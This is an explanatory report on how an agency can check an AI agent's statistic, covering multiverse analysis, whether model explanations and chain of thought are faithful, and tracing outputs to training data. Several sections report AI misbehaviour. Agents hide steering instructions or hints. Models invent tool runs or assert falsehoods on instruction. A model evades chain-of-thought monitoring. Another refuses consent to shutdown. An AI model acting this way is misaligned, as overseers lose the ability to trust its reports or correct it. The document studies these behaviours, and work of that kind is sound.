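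A committee member who receives only the log and code for 18.4% can't tell how much the answer depends on the choices behind it unless somebody runs the alternatives. This is true even if the agency logs each of these calculations perfectly and a colleague who reruns any of them gets the same result.

### Running a multiverse analysis

A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible. A specification is a set of choices, one for each fork. The agency could carry out a multiverse analysis, which covers every defensible specification, in four steps.

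1. **List the choices.** An official goes through the agent's query and code line by line and asks what else a competent analyst might have done. The list might include the mean or the median, withdrawals in or out, grouping cases by the year they closed or the year of application, and calendar or working days.
2. **Discard invalid options before seeing any results.** Grouping by year of application is invalid here, because many slow cases from 2025 were still open on 15 January 2026. Counting working days is valid but redundant, since it would barely change a percentage. The official writes down these reasons first, so that nobody can reject an option because of the number it gives.
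3. **Run the rest.** Two forks with two options each make four specifications. Suppose the register gives medians of 44 and 50 days without withdrawals.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| With withdrawals | 18.4% | 7.3% |
| Without withdrawals | 26.8% | 13.6% |

4. **Report the spread and the choice that matters most.** The rise is between 7.3% and 26.8%. Switching from the mean to the median lowers it by 11.1 or 13.2 points, while leaving out withdrawals raises it by 6.3 or 8.4 points, so the choice of average matters more.

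Processing times rose in all four specifications, so the committee member can be fairly confident about the direction of the change but not its size. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that readers may mistake the most frequent result for the most likely one. Here, three of the four results are above 10%, but that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the true rise is above 10%.

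### What 150 agents did with one dataset

Human analysts often disagree when they work on the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow tolerance, though 74% reached the same conclusion.

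In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) tested whether AI agents would settle on a single best method. They gave 150 agents, running on two Claude models, ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent independently tested six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed.

For volume, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) was 10.69 percentage points a year. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Within each group, the interquartile range was only 0.11 to 0.25 points. Both answers can be right, because fewer shares can change hands for more money if the price goes up. Every estimate was statistically significant, so significance tests did not reveal the disagreement.

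A single choice didn't always explain so much of the range. On market efficiency, the overall range was 2.43 points. When Gao and Xiao grouped the agents by their main choice, the ranges within the groups were still between 1.45 and 2.73 points.

Next, two AI reviewers criticised each report and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range moved by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. The spread fell by 80 to 99% within groups that converged on the same kind of measure, largely through imitation. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If an official shows an agent a well-regarded report and the agent then produces a matching figure, the match is weak evidence that the figure is right.

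Agents can also agree because they share a habit. Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI models, and 34 of them counted shares. The agents' interquartile range for volume was only 1.69 points, but measuring volume in dollars was as defensible as before. If the benefits agency asked a different company's model, it might find another defensible choice that it would miss by asking its own agent repeatedly.

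### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao then used agents to examine ten papers from a leading management journal, which they keep anonymous. One agent listed the options without judging them. A second rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid and chose the significance test, before any alternative estimates existed. A third ran the specifications, and a fourth checked its code. The median cost was $56 a paper.

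The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, then ran 1,755 specifications. A conclusion survived in a specification if the effect had the published direction and was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time.

| Paper | Specifications | Same direction | Conclusion survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
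| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| F, main evidence | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| F, secondary evidence | 74 | 68% | 20% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

Under other defensible choices, the results mostly kept their direction but often lost significance. In Paper A, the result was significant in 58% of the distinct specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another valid definition. Paper A had stated that this choice made no difference. In five of the ten papers, the agents found an explicit claim of this kind that the paper's own data did not support.

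A low survival rate may only mean that a study had too little data to give a clear result under stricter tests. A high rate can also mislead. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 specifications, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the action under study had taken place, so something else was probably producing it. Gao and Xiao didn't draw the ten papers as one random sample, so the rates don't show how fragile published research is in general.

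### Steering an agent towards an answer

Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing among defensible analyses. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how much instructions can change an agent's results. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so differences in the results couldn't come from agents estimating different things.

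Each agent also received one of five personas describing the analyst it should act as. The most sceptical persona described an analyst who expected the hypothesis to be false. The most determined persona told the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and leave that instruction out of its report. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the question. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected 57% of the determined persona's runs and 23% of the neutral persona's. Removing the rejected runs reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. The choice of model also shifted the conclusions, especially on two of the three questions.

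Personas that merely believed or doubted the hypothesis made little difference in that experiment. They made a larger difference in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), where agents studied whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The researchers told each agent what it believed and asked it to analyse the data rigorously. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration increased support, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find the opposite. The studies' results may differ because each of these agents had to try 100 specifications and then report one. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round of ten, moved apart as the agents explored, and moved further apart when they chose what to report.

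Reviewers who saw only a summary of each reported analysis rarely found a serious fault. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses from the study's four topics, and a majority of human reviewers with statistical training passed 31 of a sample of 40. The bias came from the agent's choice of which result to report, so a reviewer would need to see the other 99 attempts, which the agent discarded and an incomplete log leaves out.

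Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the defensible alternatives. To calculate it, an analyst finds the share of valid specifications whose results are at least as high as the reported one and the share whose results are at least as low, then doubles the smaller share. If 15 of 1,000 specifications gave a rise at least as large as the one reported, and the rest gave smaller rises, the m-value would be 2 × 0.015, or 0.03. A low m-value suggests that somebody may have picked an extreme result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong, because the unusual specification may be the best one. The m-value also depends on which specifications the analyst counted.

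For the immigration question, the central 95% of results across specifications covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error of a single analysis. An agency that published only the usual margin of error for such an estimate would leave out most of the uncertainty. The reference set cost about $100 to produce.

Bertran and colleagues recommend disclosing the exact prompts along with the code and data. A reader should know, for example, if the benefits agency has given the agent a standing instruction to "highlight growing pressure on staff".

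### Choices that a fixed list misses

An analyst can test only the forks on the list. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices into a fixed set of categories to compare them. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) report in *ForkSCOPE* that, for one group of 207 analyses of the red-card question, a third of the 1,120 extracted items fitted none of the categories.

Balaji and colleagues built their list from the analyses themselves. Their system reads each script and report, extracts every analytic action, and groups actions that answer the same question. Two actions are options at the same fork, or decision point, if doing one rules out the other, and they belong to different forks if one analyst could sensibly do both in a single script. In 204 of the agents' analyses and 19 by human teams, the system found 317 forks and 777 options. Of the most-used forks, 60% had no counterpart in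 the fixed list.

Most of the forks were rare. Only 17 were both contested and common, meaning they appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses. The total depends on the language model that does the grouping, and repeated runs on identical input gave from about 281 to 317 forks. The common forks were much more stable, so an agency would do better to focus on those than to quote a total.

Between 7 and 9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the written report. That estimate is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the reports. The benefits agency's agent made a decision of this kind when it wrote a query with no condition on withdrawals. An official who listed the forks from the agent's final sentence could easily miss it, so the first step starts with the code.

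### When the list of choices never ends

A critic can always propose another way to calculate a figure. The committee member could ask the agency to leave out cases reopened on appeal, then cases from one regional office, then cases that took more than a year, until the rise disappears. If one contrary result were enough to discredit a number, almost any number could be discredited this way.

Adding specifications can make the check worse. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that five choices with two options each produce 32 specifications. If only one option is sound for each choice, just one of the 32 specifications is fully justified, and the reader learns very little from the average of all of them.

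Experts also disagree about what belongs on the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over digital technology use and teenagers' well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a large multiverse-style analysis on three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, ran their own analysis of the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and well-being. Rohrer and colleagues worry that every researcher may end up with their own multiverse. They value the method for thinking about how an analysis could have differed, but doubt that it can settle which answer is right.

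One way to answer the critic is to set the rules for valid options in advance. Gao and Xiao's agents required each option to measure the quantity the claim is about, suit the data statistically, and not duplicate another option. A critic who proposes a new specification then has to show that it meets the same conditions.

The first condition matters most for the 18.4%, provided that the agency has defined the quantity it is measuring, as statisticians require. If the claim is about how long the typical applicant waited for a decision, the calculation should not use the mean or include withdrawn cases, and the answer is 13.6%. If it is about the average time a case stayed open, withdrawals count and the answer is 18.4%. Part of the original spread arose because "took longer" could refer to either quantity. Rohrer and colleagues cite a similar finding by Auspurg, who reanalysed a large multiverse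 study and found that much of its variation came from models that were no longer justified once she had chosen a clear target.

Careful people can still set different rules. When an OpenAI model repeated Gao and Xiao's whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For Paper H, it chose a different significance test, and the survival rate was 38% instead of zero. For Paper I, it never proposed the control for existing trends that the first assessment had applied throughout, and the rate was 46% instead of 10%. Setting the rules early stops people from choosing them by their results, but it doesn't make the rules correct. The agency should therefore publish the rejected options with its reasons, and have someone who hasn't seen the alternative results decide which options to reject. If a critic's specification meets the rules, the agency has to say that its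 claim depends on which specification is used, even if the critic's is only one among 200.

The other reply is to disclose in proportion to the stakes. Gao and Xiao suggest that authors list the important alternatives they considered but didn't use, with a brief reason for each, without expecting them to estimate every conceivable one. In a letter to the committee member, the agency could give the 26.8% and 7.3% alongside the 18.4% and explain its choice in a sentence or two. If the government used the figure to set the agency's budget or extend its legal deadlines, the agency should run the full analysis and publish the rules, the code and every result. An agent can do the calculations for tens of dollars, but officials still have to decide which options are defensible.

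## Asking the model to explain its own number

The agency could answer the committee member most quickly by asking the agent how it got 18.4% and forwarding what it writes. The agency may also already have an explanation in the chain of thought the model wrote before giving the figure. The FRC suggests including the chain of thought in a tool's output.

A chain of thought can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input as the model continues writing, but a justification written later, when someone asks for one, can't have affected it. The model can base that justification on the earlier conversation and on what it learned in training about how people explain such figures. If an official asks in a new conversation without pasting in the log, the model can draw only on its training.

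### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95 and, when asked how, replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and then added the tens.

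The researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One was approximate and put the sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. Together they gave 95.

Researchers can't identify a model's method directly from its neurons, because each neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept. They recorded how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers then drew a graph of the features that contributed most to the answer.

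A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers also changed features in the real one. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Claude completed a journal citation and had to add the volume number, 36, to 1959 to get the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, Claude wrote 1998.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. It doesn't trace what determines which parts of the text the model attends to. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the result takes a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The benefits agency's run was much longer, and the agency can't see inside a commercial model, so it couldn't offer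 a graph like this for the 18.4%.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a separate process. One sum in one small model doesn't show how often this happens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted the internal pattern for a chosen concept in a model and tested whether the model's reports about itself changed to match. Sometimes they did, so models have a limited ability to report on their own workings. But the paper also warns that models often make such reports up, and a reader can't tell from the wording when they have.

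### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku's step-by-step working could mislead too. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get this value. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working led to those instead. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, Claude calculated it as 8 whatever answer they suggested.

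Other researchers have measured, without looking inside the model, how often its reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

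*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and for each one another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended heavily on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
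|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, but judging the same responses a different way gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A model's faithfulness rate therefore means little without the details of the test.

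An official who reads only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgments. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers that users would see. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 93% and 0%. An agency that wants to know what influenced a figure should save the reasoning if its supplier provides it.

Agents get much of their information through tools, and their reasoning records the influence of that information less well than the influence of user messages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The analysis included only cases in which the model took no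 firm position without that evidence. When an answer followed the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the evidence had come from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably remove it.

Those questions were about opinions, so the rates don't carry over to a calculation. But suppose the benefits agency's agent searched a shared mailbox and found an email in which the director hoped for "clear evidence of pressure on staff". If the email swayed the agent towards using the mean, it might not mention the director in its reasoning.

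*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning can also be unfaithful on standard test questions, where nobody has planted anything. According to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning is more dependable when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. The same paper cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Most of a long chain of thought may therefore have no effect on the answer, so its length doesn't show how much of it was used.

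### Steps the model never took

An explanation can also describe actions that never happened. In 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 described running code when it had no way to run any. Such a false account makes a figure especially hard to doubt, because readers rightly trust computed numbers more than recalled ones.

Newer models do this less. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how earlier models often invented tool calls and results, presenting them as if a database had replied. On prompts that called for a capability the model lacked, Mythos Preview avoided inventing things 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports a similar change in the summaries models write about code. In Anthropic's test, 4.6%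 of Fable 5's summaries were still dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its September report on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, finds the model less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But the report also finds it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows an operator's instruction to assert something it knows is false. If the benefits agency's standing instructions say that its processing times exclude withdrawn cases, the agent might repeat that even if its query included them.

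Written reasoning may also be getting less revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they describe what it can do more than what it usually does.

For claims about actions, the agency has a simple remedy, because the log shows which tools the agent called.

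### What a reviewer can use

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but it still proves that the answer is 95. Six and nine make 15, and three, five and the carried one make nine. Anyone can check these steps, which would be just as valid if a person had written them.

Readers can also catch bad working by checking it. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so anyone with a calculator could reject Claude's 0.8 without knowing that Claude had worked backwards.

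An explanation also saves time by showing a reviewer where to look. The log of a long run may contain hundreds of steps, and a sentence such as "I removed 40 duplicate cases" points the reviewer to one of them, which is useful even if the sentence turns out to be wrong.

The agency should therefore accept from an explanation only what it can verify without the explanation. Suppose an official asks the agent how it got 18.4%, and it replies:

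> I took from the case register the applications that ended in a decision, leaving out withdrawals, and compared their mean durations for the two years. The mean rose by 18.4%. I used the mean because it is the standard measure of processing time.

This reads well, and it suits a sentence about how long "decisions" took. An official can go through it as follows.

| Statement | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
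| The data came from the case register | The query in the log and the fingerprint of the saved extract | True |
| The agent left out withdrawals | The query has no condition that removes them, and leaving them out gives 26.8% | False |
| The mean rose by 18.4% | Rerun the saved code | True for all cases, including withdrawals |
| The mean is the standard measure | The agency's written definitions and earlier publications | Depends on what they contain |
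| The agent chose the mean for that reason | Nothing in the log can confirm it | Unverified |

The figure is correct, but the model's explanation of it is wrong. If the agency had forwarded the reply unchecked, the committee member would have believed that the wait for a decision rose by 18.4%, when by that definition it rose by 26.8%. Rejecting the figure because of the bad explanation would also have been a mistake, since 18.4% is the correct rise for all cases.

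The official could catch the error because the explanation was specific. No check would have found fault with "I analysed the records and compared the two years", and the committee member would have learned nothing from it. The agency should ask which table the agent used, which cases it included and what formula it applied, because somebody can compare those details with the code. The explanation may still leave out a choice that the agent did not identify, so the official also has to read the query.

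### Questioning a model and questioning an expert

Human experts can't fully observe their own reasoning either. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. An economist who says she chose the mean because it is standard may have copied last year's spreadsheet and thought of the reason later. It would be unfair to reject a model's explanation because of a weakness that people share.

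But a court can put the economist under oath and punish her for lying, and the other side can ask for her notes and confront her with what she wrote in an earlier case. The court in Matter of Weber learned through questioning that the expert couldn't recall his prompt. A model asked in a new conversation for the prompt it was given might make up a plausible one.

An official can question a model for hours, but the model faces no penalty for a false answer. It also has no information about the January run except what the software includes in its input. By the time of a hearing, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the official would be questioning a different one.

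The oath deters a witness from lying but doesn't improve her insight into her own mind. Partly for that reason, a person's word alone is not enough support under either the Joiner decision or AS 1105. The agency would apply much the same rule to its agent.

Unlike a witness, a model can be tested by repeating the original request many times. The agency can run it 50 times with the director's email in the mailbox and 50 times without it, each time in a new conversation, and count how often the agent uses the mean. If the agent uses the mean in 45 runs with the email and 20 without it, the email affects its choice, regardless of the agent's explanation. This test measures the agent's tendency but can't establish what happened in the January run.

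## Tracing the number to the model's training data

A model's parameters come from its training data, so someone who distrusts its explanation of a number could look for the training documents that led it to write that number. An influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s, estimates how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

To measure directly how a training example affected the number, one can delete the example, retrain the model and compare the two outputs. This takes one training run per example, and a language model may learn from billions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining.

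### The formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning. For a training example z and an output q, they calculate:

influence of z on q = −∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

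- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training example's loss. It has one entry for each parameter, showing how much the loss on that example would rise if the parameter went up slightly. Training lowers the loss, so the example pushes each parameter the other way.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Where it curves sharply, the other examples resist the push and the parameters hardly move. The inverse therefore converts a push into a distance.
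- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the output's loss, which converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output. (The small T means that you multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.)

The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the loss gradient. A negative result means that giving the example more weight would lower the output's loss, making the output more likely.

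### Removing one number from an average

For example, a model with a single parameter might learn one number that is as close as possible to 2, 4 and 9. The loss for each example is half the squared distance between the example and the model's number. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the model gives 5.

For simplicity, this example tracks the model's answer instead of its loss, so the output's gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, the second derivative of half a squared distance. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the 9's influence is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4.

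This is a rate of change per unit of weight. Each of the three examples has a weight of 1/3, so removing the 9 changes its weight by −1/3, and the estimated change in the answer is −1/3 × 4, or −1.33. The actual change is −2, because the mean falls from 5 to 3 when only 2 and 4 remain.

The estimate is too small because the formula measures the slope at the starting point and extends it as a straight line. As the 9 loses weight, the 2 and the 4 make up a growing share of the remaining weight, and each further reduction lowers the mean by more. For a mean of n numbers, the estimated change is the example's distance from the mean divided by n, while the true change is that distance divided by n − 1. With 300 numbers averaging 5, removing a 9 lowers the mean by 4/299, or 0.01338, and the estimate is 4/300, or 0.01333.

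A language model is trained on so many examples that this error hardly matters when only one is removed. The other problems are harder to fix.

### Making it work for a language model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoided building it by calculating only its effect on a particular gradient. On a simple model that classified handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of removing a training example and retraining.

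Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately and represents its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. They also processed dozens of outputs together, so they didn't have to recalculate the training examples' gradients for each one.

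Their results show that influential text need not resemble the output. One test traced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were about bishops and coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was also spread over many passages, so a short list of documents would rarely explain the whole output.

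Some later methods use more information from training. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) saves the model's state during training, then works backwards through every step, adding up what each example contributed to the output. SOURCE approximates the same calculation by dividing the training run into a few segments. TrackStar, like EK-FAC, needs only one saved version of the model, and it compresses the gradients to handle more data.

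### Testing the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually measure accuracy by removing many examples at once.

1. They remove a random share of the training data, such as 1%, retrain the model, and record its loss on the output they are studying.
2. They add up the influence estimates for the removed examples to predict that loss.
3. They repeat this for many random subsets.
4. They rank the retrained models by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate how well the two rankings agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

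*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods in this way, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The comparison covered GPT-2's fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Several saved versions of the model | 0.387 |
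| EK-FAC | One saved version | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One saved version | 0.184 |

The score depends only on the order of the predictions. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, the estimated effects of removing each number are +1, +0.33 and −1.33, while the true effects are +1.5, +0.5 and −2. The estimates are in the right order, so the method would score 1 even though each is a third too small. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly, while EK-FAC's predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

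When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. Its accuracy fell as they removed more data, because the linear estimate then has to extrapolate further. MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each output someone wants to explain. That is practical for a small fine-tuning job, but hardly for a commercial model that took months to train.

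Nobody can run the retraining test on the largest models either. *LoRIF* (2026) reports influence estimates for open models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, but used a substitute test because repeated retraining was infeasible.

### Why the estimates can be fragile

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss. Neural networks can have many equally good low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found influence estimates unreliable for a variety of deep networks. On a very large image collection, even deleting an example and retraining gave noisy results, so there was no reliable result to check the estimates against.

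*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence-function estimates agreed with retraining for a simple statistical model but not for neural networks. The estimates came much closer to how a neural network would change if a training example were given more weight while a penalty kept the model near its current parameters and predictions. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this change, but did not test how well it reflects what happens in training.

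Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can differ if they start from different random parameters or see the examples in a different order. Most methods can therefore predict only what would happen on average if someone trained a new model, but the committee member's question is about the model that wrote the sentence. MAGIC can address that question because Ilyas and Engstrom hold the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed.

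### Tests in which researchers knew the source

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from documents they had written, so they knew which documents a good attribution method should find.

With one document per fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared in its top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented functions had distinctive names.

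A published statistic can be hard to trace to a model's training data, because many websites may repeat it in different words and a number such as 59.2 is not distinctive.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. The standard loss multiplies the gradient for each word by one minus the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives "59.2" a probability of 99%, the gradient for the word that states the fact shrinks to a hundredth of its size. Most methods then average the score over the whole document, which dilutes that word's contribution further. When Yu and colleagues changed the loss and counted only each document's highest-scoring words, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

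Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used real facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact. They also removed sentences that named only one half if that name was fairly rare. For each fact that only the first model had learned, they looked at the ten most influential sentences.

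Even with the best of three methods, only 26% of those sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, compared with 35% for a model trained on a different collection of text. In a separate breakdown for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named just one half. One influential sentence was "Buenos Aires, October 23." Some of these sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but a reader looking for its source usually wouldn't find it among them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

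The choice of method can also change the answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods that used different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words, agreed little, and the level of agreement depended on the task. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found that no method was best at every task. Someone who wanted to blame or clear a particular document could therefore try several methods and report the one that suited them. An honest investigator would choose the method before seeing any results, as with the choices in a multiverse analysis.

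### Matching text with OLMoTrace

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's words. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

OLMoTrace can search quickly because it has already sorted every stretch of the training text alphabetically, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It finds passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the longest and rarest, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem that needed the number of ways to choose four things from ten. OLMoTrace found the whole line of working, ending in 210, in the training data.

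A match like this shows that the model could have copied the line, but not that it did. Liu and colleagues state that users should not interpret the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. An influence function is meant to estimate a document's causal effect on the output.

Small changes in wording also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on passages of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match. If the agency's agent had learned a processing time from a press release and rephrased the sentence, the only exact match might be the number, which would also appear in many unrelated documents.

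### What arithmetic and factual answers depend on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare recalled answers with worked-out ones. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 80 questions. Half were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half were mathematical, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

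They then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the collection that did contain the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but had not ranked among the top 500.

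For questions about slopes, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Code or a formula for the slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One such document was a short JavaScript program that found the equation of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though their numbers differed.

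Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers. If so, tracing a calculated number back to the training data will usually lead to documents that show how to do the calculation, and none of them may contain the number itself.

The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside that sample, but they think this unlikely for such simple sums, partly because the influential documents were so relevant. They also left out fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) uses EK-FAC to study the fine-tuning examples that taught two models to solve mathematics and coding problems.

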